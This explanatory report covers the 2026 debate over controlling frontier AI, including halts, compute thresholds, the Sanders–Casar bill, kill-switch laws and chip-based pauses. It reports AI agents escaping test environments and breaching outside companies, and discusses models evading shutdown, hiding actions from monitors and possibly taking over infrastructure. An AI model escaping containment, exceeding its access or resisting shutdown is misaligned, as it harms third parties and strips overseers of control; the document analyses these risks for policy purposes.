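# Pause, nationalise or audit: the policy debate over how to control frontier AI

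## What the proposals would control, and why they came to the fore in 2026

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In 2026 a dispute over how to control these models moved from specialist circles into legislatures, above all the US Congress. Some participants want to stop the development of more capable models or cut off the computing hardware it needs. Others want to slow development, put the models under government ownership or command, or station outside auditors in the companies. Some think any central control is a mistake. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress at the start of December, and lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas to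 keep.

Each proposal takes hold at some point in the making or use of a model, and can miss what happens elsewhere.

### How a model is made, and where a government could step in

Frontier AI runs on specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units, which companies install in data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Purchases on that scale can be traced to a seller and a location, so a government can restrict them without knowing anything about the models. In March 2026, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards against the dangers of AI. However, Epoch AI also found that much of the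 world's AI computing happens outside the top laboratories, so a general limit on hardware would affect many users who do not work on frontier AI.

The next step is training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides into two stages. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it when it makes mistakes. These strengths are called weights, and anyone who has them has the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, and test it as they go. A government could require developers to get approval before they begin a training run, which is one form of licensing,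 or ban runs above a certain size. Size is usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the EU's AI Act already has thresholds based on it.

Limits based on training compute catch less than they used to. Newer "reasoning systems" get better results by using more computing during inference, when a finished model is run, to work through intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to this extra computing at the time of use. A developer under a training cap could therefore keep improving what its models can do by running them for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls the claim that training compute determines capability false at the frontier, although the research it reviews still keeps the thresholds as a first screen. Final training runs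 also took only a small share of the computing budget for research and development at all three developers that Epoch AI compared, including OpenAI. Frontier companies spend heavily on experiments to find out which ideas work, and a rule that counted only the final run would not cover them.

Once a model works, its maker can use it in-house before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. In-house versions are often riskier than public ones. Companies use "helpful-only" variants that comply with any request, and may let them do things customers' chatbots can't, such as change experimental code or launch training runs. Outsiders see almost none of this, because no customers can complain about the product and no independent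 researchers can test it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research.

Legal coverage of internal deployment is patchy. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says it "remains an open question" whether the EU's AI Act covers it at all. Laws in California and New York do address it, but Kwon and Casper point out that both leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. A federal bill they examined, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would enforce its rules only when a company releases a system to outside users.

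Product regulation traditionally begins at release. A company can keep a model's weights private and offer access through a website or programming interface, or it can publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run or alter. If the company keeps the weights private, it can still withdraw the model. The kill switch, a required ability to throttle, suspend or shut down a model in use, depends on that control. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Nathaniel Moran and Ted Lieu, would require companies to maintain a kill switch and let federal officials order its use. It is uncertain whether it would work. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Mother Jones that he knew of no AI company that had publicly done "anything equivalent to a fire drill".

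### Recursive self-improvement and superintelligence

Two ideas explain why many of the newer proposals cover training and internal use as well as release. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A model writes code and runs experiments for its successor, which then does the same work better or faster, and people contribute less each time. All of this can happen inside a company without anything being released, so a rule that applied only at release would cover the results late or never.

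How far the loop has closed is disputed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, holds that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. He has knowledge of the industry that outsiders lack, but also a commercial interest in how powerful his products look. Mother Jones noted that researchers still disagree about how much speed the loop would add and whether current methods could lead to superintelligence.

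Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, but it is hard to write a legal definition that a court could apply. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, the bill would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also cover systems capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". The law firm Crowell & Moring lists more criteria in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026): the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

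If Amodei is right, existing models already meet the criterion about accelerating research. The events of July suggest that some also meet the one about secured systems. The bill could therefore cover models now running in data centres if a system has to meet only one criterion, but it would forbid only systems that nobody has yet built if all the criteria must be met.

### From a fringe demand to bills in Congress

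Calls to stop AI development predate 2026. An open letter in 2023 asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio later joined a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it was safe. In March, a draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted both texts. In June, before anything had gone publicly wrong, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports from frontier developers.

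On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident during an evaluation of its own models. Agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had instructed them to attack it. They had also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and reached other outside parties. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI attributed no malice to the agents and said they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026).

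The later findings were harder to wave away. Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, reported that an internal research model drove most of the activity and that OpenAI had never intended it for the public. A licence to release would not have touched it. OpenAI had also overlooked several warnings in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company traced the agents' behaviour back to May and concluded, as CyberScoop (2026) put it, that alignment had failed as much as security had. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.)

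Much of the later argument depends on this last point. If weak containment were the only problem, stronger containment would fix it, and there would be little reason to slow anything else. If the agents' aims were also at fault, more capable agents with the same aims would do more damage. Amodei takes the second view and worries that within 6 to 12 months a comparable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. That timing is his forecast, and the incident itself does not establish it. Independent evidence is also limited. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what had happened, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. METR has since called for independent investigations with much deeper access, including, according to The Decoder, the ability to rerun the models and interview staff.

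At the end of July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported that month. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that laboratories can no longer guarantee to keep agents inside their test environments.

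That same July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for the means to "buy time". Semafor reported that the signatories included Amodei and senior people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For years, calls for a slowdown had come mostly from people outside the companies or people who had left them, but now some company leaders were asking for one too. On 3 September Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Later that month President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, an approach Trump calls "self-policing".

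The break-in was only part of the reason. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, told Mother Jones that the prospects for a safety bill had improved over the summer as lawmakers learned what Anthropic's newest models could do in cyberattacks. That is a separate worry, about what people might do with obedient models. He also thought that partisan gridlock would probably hold. Since then, Democrats have won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety and a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act that would add audits of recursive self-improvement. Both are still plans for the next Congress, which has not yet sat.

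### What each response would stop, and who would decide

| Response | What stops | What continues | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Training of more capable models, indefinitely or until stated conditions are met | Use of existing models, and safety research on them | Legislatures, then a regulator or treaty body that judges whether the conditions hold |
| Hardware shutdown | New data centres, chip sales, or the operation of large groups of chips | Whatever the remaining chips can support | Governments with power over the chips and the sites |
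| Pacing | Moves to the next level of capability before safety work has caught up | Training and release, at a slower rate | Companies at first; governments if the limits become law |
| National control | Private owners' final say over the models | Potentially everything, at any speed | The state, as owner or commander |
| Embedded auditing | Nothing, unless an auditor's finding triggers someone's power to block | Development under outside observation | The company, or a regulator where the law provides one |
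| No central control | Nothing | Development at whatever pace each developer chooses | Developers and their customers, under general law |

The rows cover how much AI development should go on and who should be in charge of it, two questions that much of the public argument conflates. A halt answers the first but needs some further arrangement for the second. Nationalisation, meaning state ownership or direct state command of AI companies or their models, settles who is in charge but not the pace of development. Trump has said that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". A president who believed that and commanded the laboratories would have a strong reason to make them go faster.

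Separating the questions also shows where particular opponents disagree. On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* presented alongside a reply from Casar. Both would give government the authority to block unsafe models, but they disagree about how much development to allow. Amodei calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", while Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful to control. After the head of the chipmaker Nvidia testified in December, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that technology executives cannot be trusted to police themselves. Her objection is about who should have control, and it would apply at any speed of development.

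Most of the detailed proposals combine several rows. Amodei's outline includes risk assessments before training or internal use, evaluators with employee-like access, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor. The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a federal regulator has rules in place. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, outside verifiers who found a catastrophic risk would alert the Secretary of Commerce, and Crowell & Moring note that the Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. If the Secretary ordered a training run to stop, someone with access to the company's machines would have to confirm that it had stopped, and the verifiers would already be on site.

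## The case for halting frontier development

People who want to halt frontier development usually agree with AI companies that superintelligence is achievable, perhaps soon, but disagree about what would follow. They argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and nobody could undo a failure, so development should stop until there is strong evidence that it can continue safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, gave the fullest version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

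### Why stop altogether?

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the point that developers train a model without writing its aims into it. Researchers can't yet work out from the resulting weights what the model will try to do in an unfamiliar situation. Many different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training and lead to different behaviour only later. They compare this with the human taste for sweet things, which evolved because sugar was a source of energy. People have since invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but supply almost no energy.

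On this argument, a superintelligence with even slightly wrong aims would be dangerous, because almost any long-range aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. It could harm people without hating them, simply because it had other uses for the land and energy they depend on. If it could plan and invent much better than humans, it would probably succeed.

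The step in the argument that matters most for policy is that developers might not get to learn from their mistakes. Engineers can study a collapsed bridge and build the next one differently, but if a superintelligence got out of control, there might be nobody left to study what went wrong. Developers would have to test their alignment methods on systems too weak to take over, then hope the same methods worked the first time on a system strong enough to do so.

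In a review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that this argument relies on a sudden jump in capability. He argued that if models improve in small steps, each generation is a fairly good test of the methods for the next, and researchers can use current models to help solve the problem. He also found the comparison with evolution weak, because developers can inspect and retrain a model, and evolution has no equivalent. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even gradual progress must at some point produce systems that people can't overrule, and that a model may behave well before then because it has no better option.

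The incidents of 2026 give some support to both sides. One was the break-in at Hugging Face. In another, MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports, a model at Meta hacked another company after a testing mistake gave it internet access. These models pursued a goal by means their developers didn't want, as supporters of a halt would expect. However, people found and stopped the intrusions and published what they had learned, so these failures were recoverable.

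Someone can support a halt without thinking disaster is nearly certain. If the chance of extinction were one in ten, stopping would still look sensible unless the benefits lost to delay were enormous. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two AI company employees who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill but described the risk differently. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

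The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* for this wider group in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The text is about a sentence long, which helps to explain how such different people could sign it. It gives no definition precise enough for a court, and it leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

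Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI set out how a halt could work in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members banned training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit below the scale of GPT-4. Members would also forbid some research, including work on more efficient training methods, because it could let developers build better models without exceeding the limit. People could keep using existing AI applications. Scher and his colleagues assume that the parties don't trust one another, so inspectors would track chips and check their use. They believe the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but concede that the political will doesn't exist.

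### What came of the six-month letter

The Future of Life Institute had made a more modest proposal in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its open letter called for AI laboratories to pause frontier development for six months, and for governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. The laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

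No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk launched xAI that July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed and that his company was not training GPT-5 at the time. By the end of the year, President Biden had ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The letter may have helped, but ChatGPT had already made politicians nervous, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

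Yudkowsky had refused to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause. He wrote in Time that six months was far too little and that the halt should be indefinite and worldwide. The disagreement continues, and "pause" now covers at least four proposals.

### Four proposals that people call a pause

Some proposals would pause development for a fixed term. The 2023 signatories wanted a pause of at least six months. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that governments prevent superintelligence for 20 years. A fixed term is useful in a treaty because everyone can tell when it is over, but it may end before the alignment problem is solved.

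Other proposals would keep a halt in place until certain conditions are met, however long that takes. The 2025 statement calls for scientific consensus and public support first, and MIRI would wait until development is possible without the risk of catastrophe. The length of the halt would depend largely on who judges the evidence. It could last for generations if the judges demand near certainty, or end early if they answer to a government that wants the technology.

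Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, as does Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill. The ban would have no built-in end, and Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, notes that Congress would have to pass another law to reverse it. Such a ban covers fewer systems than a general halt, so someone could support it and still want ordinary frontier models to improve. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted a similar bill with a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes it as a domestic prohibition that would be the first step towards an international one. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the bill, but bills from individual members rather than the government very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

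The weakest version is a promise to stop if everyone else does. When asked at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined it. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Such a promise requires nothing of whoever makes it until the last holdout agrees. It could still be useful if all the main developers made it publicly, because the obstacle would then be checking on each other rather than a lack of willingness.

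Sanders doesn't want to wait for that. According to MeriTalk, his office pointed out that major AI companies had said they would halt or pause if their systems became hard to operate safely or advanced faster than their safeguards. It accused the companies of doing nothing meaningful to follow through.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The bill's temporary pause applies to "advanced" AI, meaning any system trained with at least 10^25 operations. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the pause and the permanent ban on superintelligence.

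According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy one that was not already released. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.) Models already on the market could apparently stay there. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said, as quoted in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

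*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the Sanders–Casar pause as starting at once and ending when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. These conditions are administrative and don't require anyone to show that alignment has been solved, or even improved. The pause would therefore end if there were an excellent regulator but no progress on safety, while MIRI's proposal would keep the halt going in that case.

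The length of the pause is hard to predict because the president would appoint the department's secretary. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and approve permissive rules. If Congress and the president disagreed over appointments or funding, the department might go without full staffing for years, prolonging the pause. Even if they cooperated, setting up the department would take some time. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after its founding law passed in 2002, but it mostly absorbed existing agencies, whereas an AI department would have to recruit many of its specialists from the companies it regulated.

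Development above the threshold could resume after the pause, under licence. A company would need a federal charter and would have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities, Scripps News reports. The company would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call. The bill would direct the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and the sponsors want to use export controls for the same purpose.

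Under the bill, company decision-makers, and people acting outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known, serious risk, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone set out to build a superintelligence. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that employees without decision-making power would face a ten-year ban from the industry. The government could dissolve a company, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and the company could have to hand over its technology for destruction. Sanders said he had modelled the penalties on the laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

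Neither bill has left committee, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Ansari wants Democrats to make the pause, regulation and the ban their priority on the first day of the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, but Trump could veto the legislation, and The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 already rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release. Some safety campaigners also have doubts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

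### Is 10^25 operations the right line?

Training a model with 10^25 operations was rare in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, twice the threshold. By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 models above the threshold. The table compares some of its estimates with the limits in several laws and proposals. Meta published the Llama figure.

| Training operations | Model at about this level | Rule that uses this level |
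|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | | MIRI draft treaty: no training above it |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | |
| 10^25 | | Sanders–Casar pause; the EU AI Act's presumption of "systemic risk" |
| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (2023) | |
| 4 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | |
| 10^26 | | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025 bill) |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (2025) | |

So the pause would cover far more than the next generation of models. A company that wanted to train a new system comparable to GPT-4, now several generations old, would have to wait until the pause ended. The Risk Evaluation Act would not cover that training run, because its limit, which CongressDocket gives as 10^26 operations, is ten times higher than the pause's.

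The Sanders–Casar threshold is also too high in one respect. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, competed with leading American models when it came out, though its developer used only about a third of the compute that would trigger the pause. Better training methods will allow other developers to do the same. The secretary could adjust the threshold every year, but only once the department existed, and a later secretary could raise it as easily as lower it. The MIRI draft would catch a model like DeepSeek-V3, but it would also restrict many more developers. Nobody has shown that any of these thresholds marks the point where danger begins. They are convenient because a company can estimate its training compute before a run starts but learns what the model can do only later.

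### Would the pause block safety fixes?

On The Standard's account of the bill, the pause would probably prevent a company from fixing a dangerous flaw in an existing large model by fine-tuning it. Suppose that in the second month of the pause somebody found a way to make a popular model give instructions for a biological weapon. The usual remedy is to fine-tune the model on examples of the dangerous request paired with refusals. But because the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the company would not be allowed to modify or fine-tune it. The company could withdraw the model or restrict who used it. It might also be able to filter requests through a small separate model, if officials agreed that this left the original system unmodified.

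The sponsors do want dangerous models repaired. According to their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the new department would supervise the removal of capabilities such as resisting shutdown commands. Tom's Guide reports that the department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it. However, the pause would begin before the department existed, so the bar on modification would at first apply with no department to order changes or grant relief.

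There is good reason to include fine-tuning in the pause, because a ban on new pre-training alone would let companies keep improving their existing models through post-training. If safety updates were exempt, someone would have to check each one, because the same technique can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or to write better attack code. Scher and colleagues would instead allow post-training up to 10^23 operations. That limit would permit most small repairs without an official having to judge their purpose, though it would also permit some improvements in capability. Another way to allow repairs would be an emergency exemption run by CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing AI testing body.

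### Can a law define what it bans?

The most common objection to a permanent ban is that nobody can say exactly what it forbids. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, criticised the 2025 statement as too vague to turn into policy. The bill's sponsors have had to attempt a definition. Their first summary included systems that merely matched human performance. By 23 September they had narrowed the wording to systems that exceed human performance across most domains or have the capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity.

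The later version is still difficult to apply. Present models do better than nearly all people at some kinds of mathematics and worse than a child at some practical tasks, so whether a model exceeds humans in "most" domains depends on how one divides up the domains. Nobody can safely run a direct test of whether a model could destroy humanity. Developers also can't be sure before training what a model will be able to do, yet they could face 20 years in prison for a reckless mistake. American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't give people fair notice of what they prohibit.

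Supporters of a halt reply that the uncertainty is a reason to stop early. If nobody can tell which training run will produce a superintelligence, the law should stop developers well before that point, relying on signs that officials can observe. Besides superintelligence itself, the bill covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call and HK01, include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, evade shutdown, carry out unauthorised cyberattacks or improve themselves. Regulators can test for most of these. They would also see a company's plans before development began, so the company could ask about a doubtful case before risking prosecution.

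This reply is convincing for the pause, when counting operations would settle most cases. It is weaker for the years afterwards, when companies could again train above 10^25 operations with approval and the precursor list would have to determine which systems are legal. Read strictly, the list already covers the models behind the July break-in. Casar calls the provision a ban, while Stan describes one of the listed traits, a system's ability to change its own functions, as a warning sign. If the provision is a ban, some current frontier models would probably be illegal until their developers removed the capability, but the law would forbid the necessary retraining during the pause.

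## Stopping AI through its hardware

To enforce a halt, officials would have to find the computers used for training. This is easier than policing software or research ideas, which are easy to copy and share. AI chips are physical goods from a handful of suppliers, and a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of them.

Advanced AI chips depend on very few suppliers, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all of those chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors, and each of its machines is shipped in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the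 race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. A new chip plant costs tens of billions of dollars. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could secretly build a plant for frontier chips today, and that governments could halt production if they had to.

Chip purchases also leave tax records. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that a business buying $10 million of computer equipment will almost always declare the purchase, because it would otherwise lose a large tax saving.

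### How many chips does a training run take?

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a rated peak of 990 trillion operations a second, or close to 10^15, according to Wing VC's *The Inference Unbundling*. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of the peak, each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. Dividing the total number of operations in a run by that daily figure gives the number of chip-days the run needs.

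| Training operations | What the figure corresponds to | Chip-days | One way to supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Limit in MIRI's draft treaty | 29,000 | 1,000 chips for 29 days |
| 10^25 | Threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause | 290,000 | 10,000 chips for 29 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (2025) | 14.5 million | 200,000 chips for 72 days |

A training run on the scale of Grok 4 would be very hard to hide. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 200,000 of them need about 140 megawatts before cooling, and the electricity company would know. The developer couldn't easily spread the chips across small sites either, because during training every chip has to share its results with the others before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains.

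A run of 10^25 operations could be done in an ordinary commercial data centre, which could supply the roughly 7 megawatts that 10,000 chips need. A developer could instead use 1,000 chips for about ten months. To enforce a limit at that level, inspectors would need good records of who owns which chips, because they couldn't rely on noticing a huge building.

The newest models are among the hardest to train in secret. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If those chips ran at the speed of an H100, the training would have taken 4 to 6 × 10^26 operations. The true figure is probably higher because newer chips are faster.

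### Shutting down a model in use

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the company that runs it usually knows where those chips are. An emergency shutdown therefore depends less on detection than on whether someone has the authority and technical means to stop the model.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu and Moran introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, would require some AI companies to be able to stop inference, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut a system down. It would apply to companies that offer others a system built with more than $100 million of computing, at cloud prices, and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a system interfering with a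 lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through behaviour its developer didn't intend.

The company would have to obey the order while it appealed. If the Secretary didn't answer the appeal within five days, the appeal would fail, though the company could still go to court. Disobeying the order would cost it up to $20 million a day. OpenAI plans to spend about seven times that on computing in 2026, an average of about $137 million a day.

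It is doubtful whether the bill would have covered the July break-in. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they got out. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when they left the controlled environment. But the bill covers only technology that a company makes available to others, which would leave out the internal research model behind most of the activity. The Secretary couldn't order a shutdown until an incident had occurred, even if one looked certain, and the bill doesn't expressly mention stopping a training run.

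California's proposals would fill some of these gaps. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with recommendations from a panel of four outside experts. State officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence that a catastrophe was imminent or that people might lose control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that companies' emergency plans would include working with cloud providers to stop training runs and disable agents.

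Neither proposal is law. The federal bill will lapse with the current Congress. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on 1 December that four California lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report and that Newsom was planning an executive order to help agencies prepare. His successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to call a special session, which would let the laws take effect at once. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

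Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that most AI laboratories have ways to shut down their systems, The Indian Express (2026) reports, though he thinks the law may need to require them. The companies may never have tested these under realistic conditions, and Stephen Casper complains that nobody outside the companies knows of a shutdown drill. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) says California would require developers to demonstrate that they could shut their models down. According to Al Bayan, independent testers would check regularly that a model couldn't resist shutdown.

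Only one real case resembles a rehearsal for shutting down a model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday. That Friday the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter restricting foreign access to the model, apparently because its safeguards could be bypassed, and Anthropic took it offline the same day, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. So the government can have a model withdrawn within hours if the company cooperates and the model is running only where it is supposed to.

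A model that has copied itself to other people's machines would be harder to stop. Casper told Mother Jones that this could be only months away, and that the kill switches in the federal bills would be no use against such a model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, says that no technical measure can guarantee a shutdown, especially if a model has spread across household devices. His comments appear in HeadTopics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*, a summary of a Guardian article.

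Household devices are probably not the most urgent worry, because today's frontier models are too large to run on one at a useful speed. An escaped copy would need data-centre hardware, which the owner could turn off after finding out what was running on it. A smaller model could spread more easily. Open-weight models don't need to escape, and their developers can't turn off the copies. California's report admits that it would be difficult to disable models already running on independent servers.

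Andrew Strait, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, has a different objection, which would apply even if no model ever escaped. Agents increasingly deal with people and each other at great speed across different companies' systems, so officials might see serious damage and not know which model to stop. A kill switch is a good way to withdraw a faulty product, but it could easily fail in the kind of emergency that most worries its supporters.

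### Chips that run models but can't train them

In early October, Fithian, the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday and more than two dozen other researchers published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired pause". Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. People could go on using existing AI, but developers would gradually lose the means to build anything more capable. The researchers think the pause could last about ten years.

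The plan depends on training requiring operations that inference doesn't need. During training, chips calculate how each weight contributed to the model's errors, then adjust the weights and share the changes. A designer can leave out or restrict these operations and still have a chip that runs trained models quickly. Holliday told Nautilus that designers could also make the chips run only models that had passed a safety test.

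The strictest version would build a model's weights permanently into the chip. The company Taalas already sells a similar chip, the HC1, which contains a small Meta model with 8 billion weights. Taalas says it produces about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for each user. AI Central's *Hardwired* says this would be 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but nobody had published an independent test at the time. Such chips have a limited market because better models soon make them obsolete. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue in Mint that a pause would remove this disadvantage.

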